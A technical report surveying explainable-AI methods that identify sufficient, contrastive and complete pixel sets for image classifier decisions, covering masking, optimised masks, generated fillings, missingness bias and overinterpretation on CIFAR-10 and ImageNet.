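# Sufficient and contrastive pixel sets as explanations of image classifier decisions

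## What it means for pixels to suffice for a label or to change it

An image classifier is a program, now usually a neural network, that takes in a picture as a grid of numbers and outputs a score for each class on a fixed list. Many common networks take a grid of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels, and score it against the thousand classes of ImageNet, a public collection of photographs. The class with the highest score is the image's label, and that score, a number between 0 and 1, is the confidence. The classifier doesn't output a reason for either. The field of explainable AI tries to supply one, and some of its methods do so by identifying sets of pixels that are enough for the label on their own, or sets of pixels whose alteration changes it.

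Such a set shows what a network responds to, which may not be what a person would look at. In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024) discuss a ladybug photograph in which less than 1% of the image is enough to produce the label. They add that an explanation that makes no sense to a person may point to a fault in the classifier, so an odd-looking set does not by itself show that the method that found it has failed.

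### Masking

Researchers mask a pixel rather than delete it, because the network expects a full grid. They replace its value with a filling, such as a constant colour or a blurred copy of the picture, and run the classifier again. Chockler and colleagues write this with one variable per pixel, equal to 1 where the pixel keeps its original value and 0 where the filling replaces it. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) instead uses 1 for a masked pixel. Masking needs only the classifier's outputs, so it also works on a commercial system whose inner layers are secret.

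The values used to fill masked pixels can alter the result. Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Activation-Deactivation*, show a photograph of an ibex for which several fillings lead to pixel sets that keep the label "ibex" but contain no part of the animal. They also note that a classifier has to return some label for every input, even a plain sheet of colour. If the fully masked image gets the original label, the empty set of pixels is enough for that label and is therefore the explanation under the definition of Chockler and colleagues. ReX, the open-source tool that implements their method, checks for this case.

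A second difficulty is the number of possible sets. An image with 50,176 pixels has 2^50,176 of them, and Chockler and colleagues prove that finding an exactly minimal set is intractable in general. Most methods therefore work with superpixels, groups of pixels that they mask or show together. LIME, an older explanation tool, uses patches of similar colour or texture outlined by a separate segmentation program. ReX cuts the image into rectangular blocks itself and then subdivides them. Here, "superpixel" refers to both kinds of group.

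### Pixel sets and saliency maps

The more familiar visual explanation is the saliency map, which gives every pixel a score and usually appears as a heat map over the picture. Many maps are computed from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a pixel's value changes slightly. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) object in *What Pixels Are Enough?* that this sensitivity differs from sufficiency. A pixel may score high because a small change in it affects the output, even though the same information is present elsewhere in the image, and a pixel with a small gradient may still be necessary for the label.

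To get a set of pixels from a map of scores, someone must choose a rule for which pixels to keep, and the set depends heavily on that rule. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) took 20 brain scans in which a network had detected bleeding, rescaled the scores of several common methods to run from 0 to 1, and kept the pixels above a threshold. With thresholds below 0.1, many of the maps yielded small sets that preserved the network's output. Above 0.1, only the paper's own masks, optimised for that purpose, stayed both small and sufficient. None of the common methods found the regions whose removal would leave the network without evidence.

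The classifier's output can also determine when to stop adding pixels. Chockler and colleagues add pixels from the highest score downwards and stop as soon as the original label returns, so the resulting set has at least been tested on the network. But each larger set taken from one ranking contains every smaller one. If two separate parts of a picture are each enough for the label, no single threshold can show them as alternatives.

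### Three questions and their definitions

*Causal Identification of Sufficient, Contrastive and Complete Feature Sets in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) combines three kinds of pixel sets in one decomposition of an image: pixels that are enough for the label, pixels that change the label when altered, and pixels needed to recover the confidence that the classifier had on the whole image.

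P is the set of all pixels in an image, and S is a subset of P. The classifier gives the label label(S) when the pixels in S keep their original values and a filling masks the rest, so label(P) is the original label. P∖S is the set of pixels not in S.

- S is a **sufficient set** if label(S) = label(P), and no smaller set inside S has this property.
- S is a **contrastive set** if label(P∖S) ≠ label(P), and no smaller set inside S has this property.
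- S is a **complete set** if label(S) = label(P) and label(P∖S) ≠ label(P), and no smaller set inside S has both properties.

The clause about smaller sets makes S minimal, meaning that no part of it can be left out. S need not be the smallest such set in the image, since an image can have several minimal sets of different sizes. A sufficient set always exists, since in the worst case it is the whole image. Contrastive and complete sets exist whenever the fully masked image gets a different label from the original image.

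None of these definitions includes confidence. A set may keep the label with a score so low that the class barely ranks first, or with a higher score than the full picture's. The third question is therefore how to find a set that contains a complete set and gives the same confidence as P. Kelly and Chockler call the pixels added to the complete set adjustment pixels.

### An image with four regions

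In an invented example, a photograph is divided into four superpixels, A, B, C and D. The classifier labels the photograph "ladybird" with confidence 0.60 and gives the fully masked image a different label. Each superpixel can be shown or masked, so there are sixteen combinations, few enough to try them all. Each row below gives the results for one set of superpixels, first when only that set is visible and then when only that set is masked.

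| Set | Only this set visible | Only this set masked |
|---|---|---|
| A | ladybird, 0.25 | ladybird, 0.40 |
| B | another label | ladybird, 0.45 |
| C | another label | ladybird, 0.60 |
| D | another label | ladybird, 0.70 |
| A, B | ladybird, 0.75 | another label |
| A, C | ladybird, 0.50 | another label |
| A, D | newt | ladybird, 0.35 |
| B, C | ladybird, 0.35 | newt |
| B, D | another label | ladybird, 0.50 |
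| C, D | another label | ladybird, 0.75 |

The middle column gives the sufficient sets. A is the only single region that keeps the label, so {A} is one. Among the pairs without A, only B and C together keep it, so {B, C} is another. Every other combination that keeps the label contains A or both B and C, and is therefore not minimal.

For the contrastive sets one reads the right-hand column. Masking a single region never changes the label. Masking A and B does, as does masking A and C, or B and C. The other three pairs leave "ladybird" in place, and any three regions include one of the pairs that already work. The contrastive sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C}. Each of these pairs also keeps the label when shown alone, with confidence 0.75, 0.50 and 0.35, and no single region passes both tests, so the same three pairs are the complete sets. (As for the confidence of the whole image, {A, B}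 overshoots it, and adding D brings the score down from 0.75 to exactly 0.60.)

Region A is enough for "ladybird", but masking A doesn't change the label, because B and C together are also enough. The same thing happens with a real photograph of a tandem bicycle in *Contrastive Explanations*, a page of the ReX manual. A small set of pixels is enough for "tandem", but masking only those pixels doesn't change the label, because other parts of the bicycle are also enough. In the brain scans of *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations*, the set that was enough for the network's output covered one or two of the bleeds in a scan, never all of them, while the set whose removal took away the evidence included part of every bleed. A doctor who saw only the sufficient set might conclude that the network had missed the other bleeds, but the set doesn't support that conclusion.

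Revealing region D alongside region A changes the label from "ladybird" to "newt". This effect is easy to miss, because D alone is not enough for "ladybird" and masking it does not change the label. A classifier is monotonic here if, once it gives the original label, revealing more of the original pixels never changes that label. The classifier in this example is therefore not monotonic.

The lack of monotonicity also explains why the sufficient set {A} and the contrastive set {B, C} have no region in common. With a monotonic classifier, every sufficient set S must overlap every contrastive set T. If they did not overlap, masking T would leave all of S visible, perhaps with some other pixels. S alone keeps the label and adding pixels could not remove it, so T would not be contrastive. In the example, masking {B, C} leaves A and D visible, and adding D to A does remove the label. If the classifier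 had answered "ladybird" for A with D, it would have been monotonic. The contrastive sets would then have been {A, B} and {A, C}, each of which shares a region with both sufficient sets, {A} and {B, C}.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* proves a related result that does not require the whole classifier to be monotonic. The result holds if the tolerance for changes in the output is small and one of the two sets keeps its property no matter which pixels are added to it. The pair {A, B} meets the second condition because the label stays "ladybird" whatever is added to the pair. Such a set is robustly sufficient, in this case over all partial maskings of the other regions.

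Kelly and Chockler state that image classifiers are not monotonic in general. Their ladybug example shows at least that confidence can fall as pixels return: a network had a confidence of 0.5 on a small part of the photograph and 0.46 on the whole. This matters in practice because methods that derive explanations by formal logic usually need a monotonic or linear model to finish in reasonable time. It also means that a sufficient set is enough for the label when all other pixels are masked, but the definition does not guarantee the label when some of them are visible.

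### The same words in other senses

Several papers use the same word for different sets, though their definitions differ least for "sufficient". *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) requires a minimal sufficient set of superpixels to reach more than 90% of the whole image's score when the rest are blurred. On the four-region image, the threshold would be 0.54, which would rule out {A} and {B, C} and leave {A, B}. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* instead requires the output, averaged over many fillings, to stay within a chosen distance of the original. With a distance of 0.10 and the example's single filling, {A, B} fails because its score is too far above the original, while {A, C} passes.

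The meaning of "necessary" varies more between papers. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) define necessary reasons that correspond to what other logicians call contrastive explanations. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations* counts a set as necessary if removing it returns the output to the average over uninformative inputs. In the brain scans that average was about 0.64, so if the cut-off is one half, removing a "necessary" set may not turn a yes into a no. In *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021) measure necessity as the probability that a factor is present in cases that have the label. If the sixteen maskings of the toy image are equally likely, A has a necessity of 7/9 because it is visible in seven of the nine that keep "ladybird", although masking A alone does not change the label.

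The term "contrastive" came into the field from philosophy and psychology, where an explanation contrasts a fact P with a foil Q, the thing that might have happened instead, as the survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) recounts. *Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) stays close to this meaning and computes causes for both P and Q to compare them. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) works mainly without a particular foil. It looks for a minimal set of features whose values can be changed, with all other features fixed, to produce a different prediction. This is close to the contrastive set defined above, but it allows every possible value, whereas masking tries only one filling, so a set can meet this definition even if masking it leaves the label unchanged. *Explanations based on the Missing*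 (2018) uses "contrastive" for a method that also lists what must be absent, as a doctor's diagnosis may depend on the patient having no chills. The ReX manual's page about the tandem uses the term for a set that is both sufficient and necessary, which is the complete set defined above.

"Complete" is the least consistently used term. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* uses it for a minimal set that is both sufficient and necessary. In the first version of their paper, Kelly and Chockler use it for a set that restores the exact confidence, and the *Complete Explanations* page of ReX's manual describes the same thing as a contrastive explanation plus adjustment pixels. In *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (2020), the complete reason is a logical formula that joins all the sufficient reasons with "or". A sufficient reason in that work has to hold whatever the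 other features are, so for the toy image the formula would amount to "at least two of A, B and C are visible", which no single region or pair expresses. *Explanations based on the Missing* uses "complete" for both the features that must be present and those that must be absent. Researchers who build saliency maps call a map complete when the classifier's output can be recovered from the map and the image together.

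The rest of this report uses the three definitions above, even where a source uses different terms. Masking a contrastive set changes the label, but the set need not keep the label when shown alone. Kelly and Chockler call this a necessary explanation in the revised version of their paper. A complete set changes the label when masked and keeps it when shown alone. A 1-complete set is a complete set enlarged until it gives the same confidence as the whole image.

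## Masks optimised to keep a label or to destroy it

Testing all sixteen combinations was enough for the four-region example, but a real photograph has too many combinations to test. Two 2017 papers instead treated the choice of pixels as an optimisation problem. They used one search to find a small region that keeps the label and another to find a small region whose removal destroys it.

### Two searches over continuous masks

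Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, gave every pixel u a mask value m(u) anywhere between 0 and 1. At 1 the pixel keeps its original value, at 0 the filling replaces it, and in between the two mix. If x is the image and r the filling, the classifier receives the blend

B(m) = m·x + (1 − m)·r

and returns a confidence f(B(m)) in the original label. To keep the label with few pixels, one looks for the mask that minimises

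λ·Σ m(u) − f(B(m)),

and to destroy it by hiding few pixels, the mask that minimises

λ·Σ (1 − m(u)) + f(B(m)).

The number λ is a price per pixel, charged on visible pixels in the first search and on hidden pixels in the second.

Allowing mask values between 0 and 1 makes the search feasible. If a pixel could only be on or off, measuring the effect of switching it would require running the classifier again. With a continuous mask, a small change in m(u) slightly changes the blend and therefore the confidence, and one backward pass through the network gives the size of that effect for every pixel. Gradient descent then repeatedly moves all the mask values a little in the direction that lowers the total. Fong and Vedaldi used 300 steps. The method needs the network's derivatives, which a closed commercial system doesn't provide, and it can settle on a mask that is better than similar masks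 but not the best overall. As with a saliency map, the final mask values define a set of pixels only after someone chooses a cut-off.

These objectives trade size against confidence, so their solutions need not be sufficient or contrastive sets as defined earlier. On the four-region image, with a penalty of 0.1 per visible region, the first objective is 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 for {A} and 0.20 − 0.75 = −0.55 for {A, B}, the lowest value of all sixteen combinations. Although A alone is enough for "ladybird", no penalty gives {A} the lowest value, because any penalty high enough to give {A} a lower value than {A, B} also gives the empty set a lower value than {A}.

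A more serious difficulty is that the search can exploit flaws in the network. One of Fong and Vedaldi's masks drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup, and another put sharp-edged patches in the sky instead of hiding the pole that it was supposed to remove. Both changed the network's answer without hiding the object. Fong and Vedaldi therefore optimised a coarse mask of 28 by 28 values, enlarged it to the size of the image, shifted the image at random by a few pixels during the search, and added a penalty on roughness. The search for a destroying mask then minimises

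λ₁·Σ (1 − m(u)) + λ₂·Σ |∇m(u)|^β + the average of f(B(m)) over the shifts,

where ∇m(u) is the difference between neighbouring mask values and β is 3. They also preferred blur to a constant colour or noise, because blur creates fewer sharp edges. With these restrictions the masks could reveal something about the network. For a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask picked out the spoon and not the jar of sauce. Hiding each by hand confirmed that the spoon mattered more, and the training photographs for that class did seem to contain more spoons than jars.

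The names "smallest sufficient region" and "smallest destroying region" come from Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*. Their example is a photograph of several seals. A small region with part of one seal's face was enough for over 90% confidence, while the destroying region was much larger. They wanted one mask that did well on both counts and minimised

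λ₁·TV(m) + λ₂·mean(m) − log f(B(m)) + λ₃·f(B(1 − m))^λ₄.

TV(m), the total variation, is the sum of squared differences between neighbouring mask values. The third term is small when the selected region keeps the label, and the last is small when hiding that region removes the label. A mask that makes both terms small comes close to a complete set, though the formula guarantees neither property. Dabkowski and Gal trained a second network on 250,000 images to produce each mask in one pass, without optimising it separately for each picture. The network processes more than a hundred images a second.

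They also gave an early account of how the filling itself can influence a classifier. Painting a region green removes what was there but may add evidence for grass, and so for animals that often appear on grass, such as giraffes. To keep the second network from adapting to any one filling, they varied the filling at random during training, using a strong blur half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise.

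### Generated fillings

A generative model can fill the hidden region with content that fits its surroundings. *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (Chang, Creager and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea in its method FIDO, short for filling in the "dropout", the pixels that a random process has removed. The goal is to find the classifier's average output over all plausible content for the hidden region, given the visible pixels. The generative model supplies samples of that content.

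FIDO assigns each pixel a probability θ(u) of being kept or replaced. At every step it draws a batch of masks from these probabilities, fills the holes, runs the classifier and adjusts θ. Each mask consists of zeros and ones, so it marks exactly which pixels the generator must fill, and the classifier never receives a half-faded object. A random draw has no derivative, so FIDO computes gradients using a smooth approximation to it. One image takes about a minute on a graphics processor.

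Chang and colleagues ran the keep-the-label search with six fillings on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Dabkowski and Gal proposed the crop score in the table below. To compute it, one crops the image to the smallest rectangle around the selected pixels, enlarges the crop to full size and classifies it. The score is the logarithm of the crop's share of the image (shares below 5% count as 5%) minus the logarithm of the classifier's confidence, so lower is better. The localisation error is the share of images in which the rectangle fails to match a box people drew around the object.

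| Filling | Crop score | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Average colour | 0.836 | 53.1% |
| Blur | 0.766 | 51.6% |
| Random colours | 0.728 | 50.8% |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 0.543 | 46.7% |
| Variational autoencoder, a generative model | 0.433 | 50.2% |
| CA-GAN, a stronger generative model | −0.021 | 57.0% |

Masks found with CA-GAN were more concentrated and had fewer pixels outside the object's box, while those found with grey, blur or noise had more stray specks and lines in the background. The crop score is good evidence for the difference because it involves no filling. The high localisation error is less damaging than it looks, since a mask that covers only a bird's head will not match a box around the whole bird. In another test, on 1,533 images, Chang and colleagues counted how many pixels had to change before the classifier's score fell by a given amount. FIDO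 with CA-GAN needed the fewest, but the test may have favoured it because CA-GAN also supplied the replacement pixels.

Chang and colleagues put CA-GAN into Fong and Vedaldi's continuous search, but the generator alone was not enough to match FIDO. The crop score on 1,000 images, where lower is better, ranged from 0.535 to 1.426 depending on the threshold, compared with −0.092 for FIDO. They also found more artifacts when they searched for a destroying region than for a sufficient one. They think this is probably because a destroying mask succeeds if it raises any of the other 999 classes, whereas a sufficient mask has to support one particular class.

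Generated content may restore the evidence that the mask removed. If the visible pixels show a beak, a good generator may draw a bird around it, so that the visible pixels are enough for the label only in combination with the generated ones. In *Contrastive Counterfactual Visual Explanations With Overdetermination*, White, Ngan and colleagues (2021) argue that black pixels can take the whole image outside the training distribution, while a blur or a neutral generated patch may resemble the original so closely that the region seems less important than it is. They take their replacements from a generated image of a contrasting class. *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs* (2021) criticises generative fillings for imposing too much regularity and uses "knockoffs" in FIDO instead. These are artificial variables that imitate the statistical relations among the original ones without carrying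 their information about the label.

### Sufficiency, necessity and the range between them

Dabkowski and Gal combined the two searches but did not examine how the combined answer relates to the separate ones. Beepul Bharti, Paul Yi and Jeremias Sulam study this relationship in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, and they average over many fillings instead of using one.

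Let f(x) be the network's output for the image x. For a set of pixels S, let f_S(x) be the average output when the pixels in S keep their values and a reference distribution supplies the rest. That distribution could be a single grey image, a collection of training images or a generative model. If S is empty, the average is f_∅, the output to expect when the network has no information about this image. Two gaps then measure the quality of S:

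- sufficiency gap = |f(x) − f_S(x)|
- necessity gap = |f_{P∖S}(x) − f_∅|

They turn the paper's definitions of "sufficient" and "necessary", described earlier, into quantities to minimise. The sufficiency problem is to find the set of at most τ pixels with the smallest sufficiency gap, and the necessity problem does the same for the necessity gap. The unified problem minimises a weighted sum,

α·(sufficiency gap) + (1 − α)·(necessity gap),

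with α between 0 and 1. Neither gap can be negative, so if the sum equals ε, the sufficiency gap is at most ε/α and the necessity gap at most ε/(1 − α). A sum of 0.05 with α = 0.5 keeps both gaps within 0.10. With α = 0.9 the same sum still allows a necessity gap of 0.5, which is hardly a guarantee.

The main theorem builds on the overlap result described earlier, which requires a permitted gap of less than half the distance between f(x) and f_∅. If a sufficient set of τ₁ pixels stays sufficient and a necessary set of τ₂ pixels stays necessary whatever pixels one adds to them, their union is both sufficient and necessary, and it has fewer than τ₁ + τ₂ pixels. If one set contains the other, the larger set is already both sufficient and necessary.

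Bharti, Yi and Sulam connect the gaps to information about the label and to the Shapley value. If the filling follows the true distribution of the hidden pixels given the visible ones, and the network outputs the true probability of the label, a small sufficiency gap means that the other pixels add almost no information about the label beyond what S provides. The Shapley value is a rule from game theory that credits each player with its average contribution. If S and the remaining pixels are the two players and α is one half, the Shapley value of S is at least |f(x) − f_∅| minus the weighted sum, so a small sum guarantees S a large share of the credit.

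For images, the method solves a relaxed problem that adds the familiar penalties on mask size and roughness to the weighted sum. In the brain-scan experiment, each of the 512 by 512 mask values is the probability of keeping a pixel. The search runs for 1,000 steps and averages over ten sampled masks at each step. The reference distribution is a single image, the average of the training scans, so the result about information doesn't apply to these masks, and the averaging is over masks instead of fillings.

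The network was a ResNet18, a standard image classifier, trained to detect bleeding on a collection of 752,803 scans. On the 20 scans tested, the sufficient masks lay almost entirely inside the necessary ones, and the masks for α = 0.5 were nearly identical to the necessary masks, as the theorem predicts. But the average scan, which was used as the filling, already produced an output of about 0.64 in favour of "bleeding". For a scan with an output close to 1, even an empty set would therefore have a sufficiency gap of only about 0.36.

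Their other image experiment used 30,000 photographs of celebrities and a network that detected smiles with about 94% accuracy. Here they trained one model to produce masks for all faces, partly because optimising a mask separately for each picture can exploit spurious details of that picture. On 100 smiling faces, the sufficient masks covered just the mouth, while the necessary masks also covered the dimples and eyes. The necessary masks even had smaller sufficiency gaps than the sufficient ones, though the comparison is not quite fair because the training penalised size ten times as heavily for the sufficient masks.

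Bharti, Yi and Sulam then checked examples by filling in the unfixed pixels with a diffusion model, which they had not used to produce the masks. The generated faces smiled when the sufficient pixels were fixed, and also when everything else was fixed instead, so the eyes and cheeks evidently carried enough information to restore a smile. When everything except the necessary pixels was fixed, half of the generated faces had no smile. That would count as a change of label in only half the cases under the definition of a contrastive set, but it is a success under the definition with averages if about half of the faces in the collection smile.

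The balance between the two goals also matters in small problems. In two tabular datasets with ten features each, the best set of three features changed steadily as α rose from 0 to 1. Bharti, Yi and Sulam acknowledge that the choice of reference distribution affects every result, and they leave a principled way of choosing it to future work.

### Unnatural images and what the classifier does with them

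Almost every test so far runs the classifier on pictures unlike those it was trained on. Training teaches a network to respond sensibly to photographs, but does little to constrain how it responds to a beak surrounded by black. A set of pixels found this way may therefore reflect how the network responds to whatever replaced the removed pixels, rather than what led it to label the original photograph as it did.

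Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured this effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and recorded the labels from ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. The new labels had largely lost any relation to the content once a quarter of the picture was black, and with half of it black the labels shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The label also changed quickly when the researchers blacked out the least important patches first, so the loss of evidence cannot be the main cause. Filling the patches with an average colour, a random colour or random pixels instead gave similar results. Blur reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise a fully blurred picture, so blurring had not removed the information.

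The same problem affects explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, and the regions it ranked highest agreed across colours hardly more than random choices would. They also adapted Fong and Vedaldi's search to black patches, and hiding the patches that these masks marked as most important changed the label no faster than hiding random ones. This is weaker evidence against the original method than it seems, because Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur and the test itself blacked out patches. If almost any black patch disturbs the network, the test can't distinguish a good mask from a bad one.

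A filling that biases the network towards "crossword puzzle" makes a sufficient set too large, because extra pixels are needed to keep the original label. It also makes a contrastive set too small, because the filling itself helps change the label. The average brain scan in the experiment above has the opposite effect, because it already supports the label.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) examines two common tests of saliency maps. "Insertion" starts from the filling alone and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, while "deletion" starts from the whole image and fills those pixels in first. With ResNet-50 and more than 15 saliency methods, the ranking of methods under deletion depended heavily on the filling. The paper also proves that, even for a linear model, a zero filling and a noise filling make different methods optimal. Rankings under insertion were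 steadier, but 80% of the insertion score arose on images far from the training data, while 80% of the deletion score arose on images still close to it. Testing a small sufficient set is much like the start of insertion, since the image contains a few real pixels and is otherwise filling. The objection is therefore stronger for sufficient sets than for small contrastive ones, which leave most of the photograph intact.

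Picard and colleagues also compared fillings by how much information they remove and how far they move the image from the training data, judged by the network's internal features. None of the existing fillings did well on both. Those that removed more information moved the image further from the training data, and inpainting, which generates content to match the surroundings, had the same trade-off. For most fillings, the network assigned a class with high confidence even when the filling covered the whole image.

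Studies report similar effects outside ordinary photographs. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) used maps of defects on silicon wafers. With a zero filling, explanations of a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a list of patches, had an advantage on the deletion test. With blur, that network and a related one ranked last, and the related network's score rose from 0.440 to 0.700, where lower is better. Zero was still a reasonable choice, because it is also the value of the empty background in these maps. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) examines how the choice of filling affects explanations of flood detection from radar images. Calm water looks dark in these images, so a black patch may itself suggest a flood. For sound, *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026)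 replaced entire recordings with silence, an average signal or noise, and each filling produced a different pattern of classes.

### Replies to the objection

One reply is to improve the filling. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues for generated content because it keeps images plausible, which matters in fields where experts have to judge the result. Picard and colleagues instead propose an image optimised so that the features in the network's second-to-last layer are all zero. This image depends on the network but not on the photograph, and it balanced removing information with staying near the training data better than the other fillings they tried. A filling may achieve only one of the two aims, plausibility to a person or neutrality for the network.

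The second approach is to change what the network does with missing pixels. A vision transformer can leave hidden patches out of its input, so no filling is needed. When Jain and colleagues did this, the labels stayed stable or changed to related classes, and LIME's explanations clearly outperformed random ones. The technique works only for networks of this type, and it rules out a continuous mask because each patch must be either included or left out whole. For ResNet-50, they retrained the network with half of the patches blacked out, which greatly reduced the bias. However, the explanations then describe the retrained network, which may rely on different pixels from the original.

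*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) proposes a correction that takes less computation. Its opening example is a network that correctly detects a brain tumour but classifies the scan as healthy when irrelevant parts are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible. The paper measures the bias by comparing how often the network predicts each class before and after random masking, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The method, MCal, leaves the network unchanged and applies a linear correction, Wz + b, to its raw class scores z. W and b are fitted so that the corrected prediction for a masked image matches the network's prediction for the whole image, preferably with a separate correction for each proportion of hidden pixels.

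MCal reduced the bias across medical images, text and tables. It often did better than retraining or changing the architecture, although retraining was better on the brain scans. Sridhar and colleagues conclude that much of the bias is superficial, since a linear adjustment at the output can remove it. But MCal's training rewards restoring the original label even when the mask has hidden the evidence for it, and a pixel set that is sufficient after correction may not be sufficient for the network that people use.

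Researchers can also keep the same network and test a finished mask with fillings that the search did not use. Fong and Vedaldi did this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They simplified their masks to on-or-off regions and hid those regions with a constant colour, noise and blur in turn. The network's confidence fell quickly with all three. Such agreement makes it less likely that a mask depends on a peculiarity of one filling, but it cannot rule out a bias that several fillings share, as black, average and random colours did in the measurements on ResNet-50.

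## Confident labels from a small fraction of the pixels

Fong and Vedaldi's search trades the size of the pixel set against the network's confidence, so the confidence on the remaining pixels isn't known in advance. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) set the required confidence first, then look for a small set of pixels that reaches it. When they later applied the method to photographs, they found networks that were 99% confident of a label from about two dozen scattered pixels.

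### Backward selection

Let f(S) be the classifier's confidence in the original label when the pixels in S keep their values and the average value over the dataset replaces the rest. S is a **sufficient input subset** if

f(S) ≥ τ, and no smaller set inside S reaches τ.

The researcher chooses the threshold τ, and the definition applies only to images that the classifier already labels with confidence of at least τ. A sufficient set as defined earlier only has to keep the label ranked first. The new condition is stricter for any τ above one half, because a class with more than half of the total score always ranks first. On the four-region image, {A} is a sufficient set, but the classifier's confidence on it is 0.25, which is too low for τ = 0.5.

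The search starts with the whole image. At each step it tries masking each remaining pixel, then masks the one whose removal leaves the confidence highest. It records the order and continues until every pixel is masked. Then it restores the pixels in reverse order and stops as soon as the confidence reaches τ. Stopping the masking when the confidence first drops below τ would be faster, but the confidence can recover as more pixels are masked, so continuing may reveal a smaller subset.

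With τ = 0.5, the search on the four-region image first masks D, raising the confidence to 0.70. It then masks C, raising the confidence to 0.75 with only A and B visible. Neither A nor B reaches 0.5 alone, so the search returns {A, B}.

The result always reaches τ, because the search has run the classifier on exactly those pixels. Removing any single pixel takes it below τ, since the search tried every such removal before stopping and none reached τ. Removing two or more pixels together might still work, because classifiers are not monotonic. The method therefore guarantees something weaker than the minimality in the definition, and it doesn't guarantee the smallest such subset in the image.

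To find more evidence for the same label, Carter and colleagues mask the first subset and repeat the search on the remaining pixels until the confidence on those pixels falls below τ. The resulting subsets never share a pixel. Masking all of them brings the confidence below τ but may not change the label, so their union is not always a contrastive set. In the example, masking A and B leaves C and D, which the classifier labels differently, so the search ends with one subset, {A, B}. It does not find {A, C}, which also reaches 0.5, because both subsets contain A.

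The first results looked sensible. For a network that reads handwritten digits, with τ = 0.7, the subsets for "4" grouped into recognisable strokes, such as a pair of parallel slanted lines. Carter and colleagues also examined 422 networks that predict whether a protein binds to a stretch of DNA. Biologists already know the binding patterns, and the subsets matched them more closely than explanations from the other methods tested. Backward selection can evidently recover real patterns, so the search does not inevitably cause odd results on photographs.

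### Two dozen pixels on CIFAR-10

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, trained three convolutional networks, ResNet20, ResNet18 and VGG16, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as airplane, ship and bird. They set τ to 0.99, and between 7,829 and 9,048 of the 10,000 test images met this threshold, depending on the network. The average subset contained 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels, and looked to a person like scattered coloured dots. A network trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input had similar subsets.

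Neural networks' confidence scores are often higher than their accuracy justifies, which could make the subsets artificially small. Carter and colleagues therefore rescaled the scores to match each network's accuracy. The average subset grew to only 2.9% of the pixels for ResNet20 and 3.5% for ResNet18. It grew to 8.3% for VGG16, but only 23 images still reached 0.99 confidence.

They call it **overinterpretation** when a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in parts of an image that contain nothing meaningful to a person. Unlike overfitting, where a network memorises its training images and performs poorly on new ones, overinterpretation does not necessarily reduce test accuracy, because the patterns may recur in the test images.

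### The batched gradient version for ImageNet

Backward selection takes about half a million runs of the network for a CIFAR-10 image, which can be done in under a minute. An ImageNet photograph sized for the network Inception v3 has 89,401 pixels and would need about four billion runs. For these images, Carter and colleagues introduced batched gradient selection. One backward pass through the network estimates how masking each pixel would change the confidence. The method then masks the 100 pixels whose masking should raise the confidence most, or lower it least, and repeats. Masking the whole image takes about 900 passes, and the second phase restores the pixels in the same blocks of 100.

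The final subset is still certain to reach τ, because the network has run on it. The guarantee on its size is weaker. A gradient describes the effect of a small change, while masking may change a pixel a lot, and the last block restored can include unnecessary pixels. The method therefore no longer guarantees even that each pixel in the subset is needed.

With τ = 0.9, Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the image on average. Across classes, the share ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40.0% for English foxhounds. The subset lay mostly on the plate and the table for a pizza, included bamboo for a giant panda, and consisted of pixels in the sky for a traffic light. Across a sample of 1,000 images, the pixels clustered along the borders, which Carter and colleagues take as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds.

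The clustering is weaker evidence than the individual subsets. Each subset is enough for the network at the chosen threshold, but an image can have many such subsets, and the location of the reported one depends on the search algorithm as well as the classifier. On CIFAR-10, batched selection also favoured the edges, while the original search gave a different distribution for the same network. For ResNet20, the original search produced a concentration along the bottom border because of how it broke ties, and random tie-breaking moved the concentration towards the centre.

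### What people recognised

To test whether the subsets are meaningless to people, Carter and colleagues asked four volunteers to sort them into the ten CIFAR-10 classes. They took 100 test images that the networks had labelled correctly with at least 99% confidence and kept the 5%, 30% or 50% of pixels that backward selection had masked last. The volunteers saw the sparsest versions first so that the fuller ones could not give the answers away.

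| Pixels kept | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| 5% | 19.2% |
| 30% | 40.0% |
| 50% | 68.2% |

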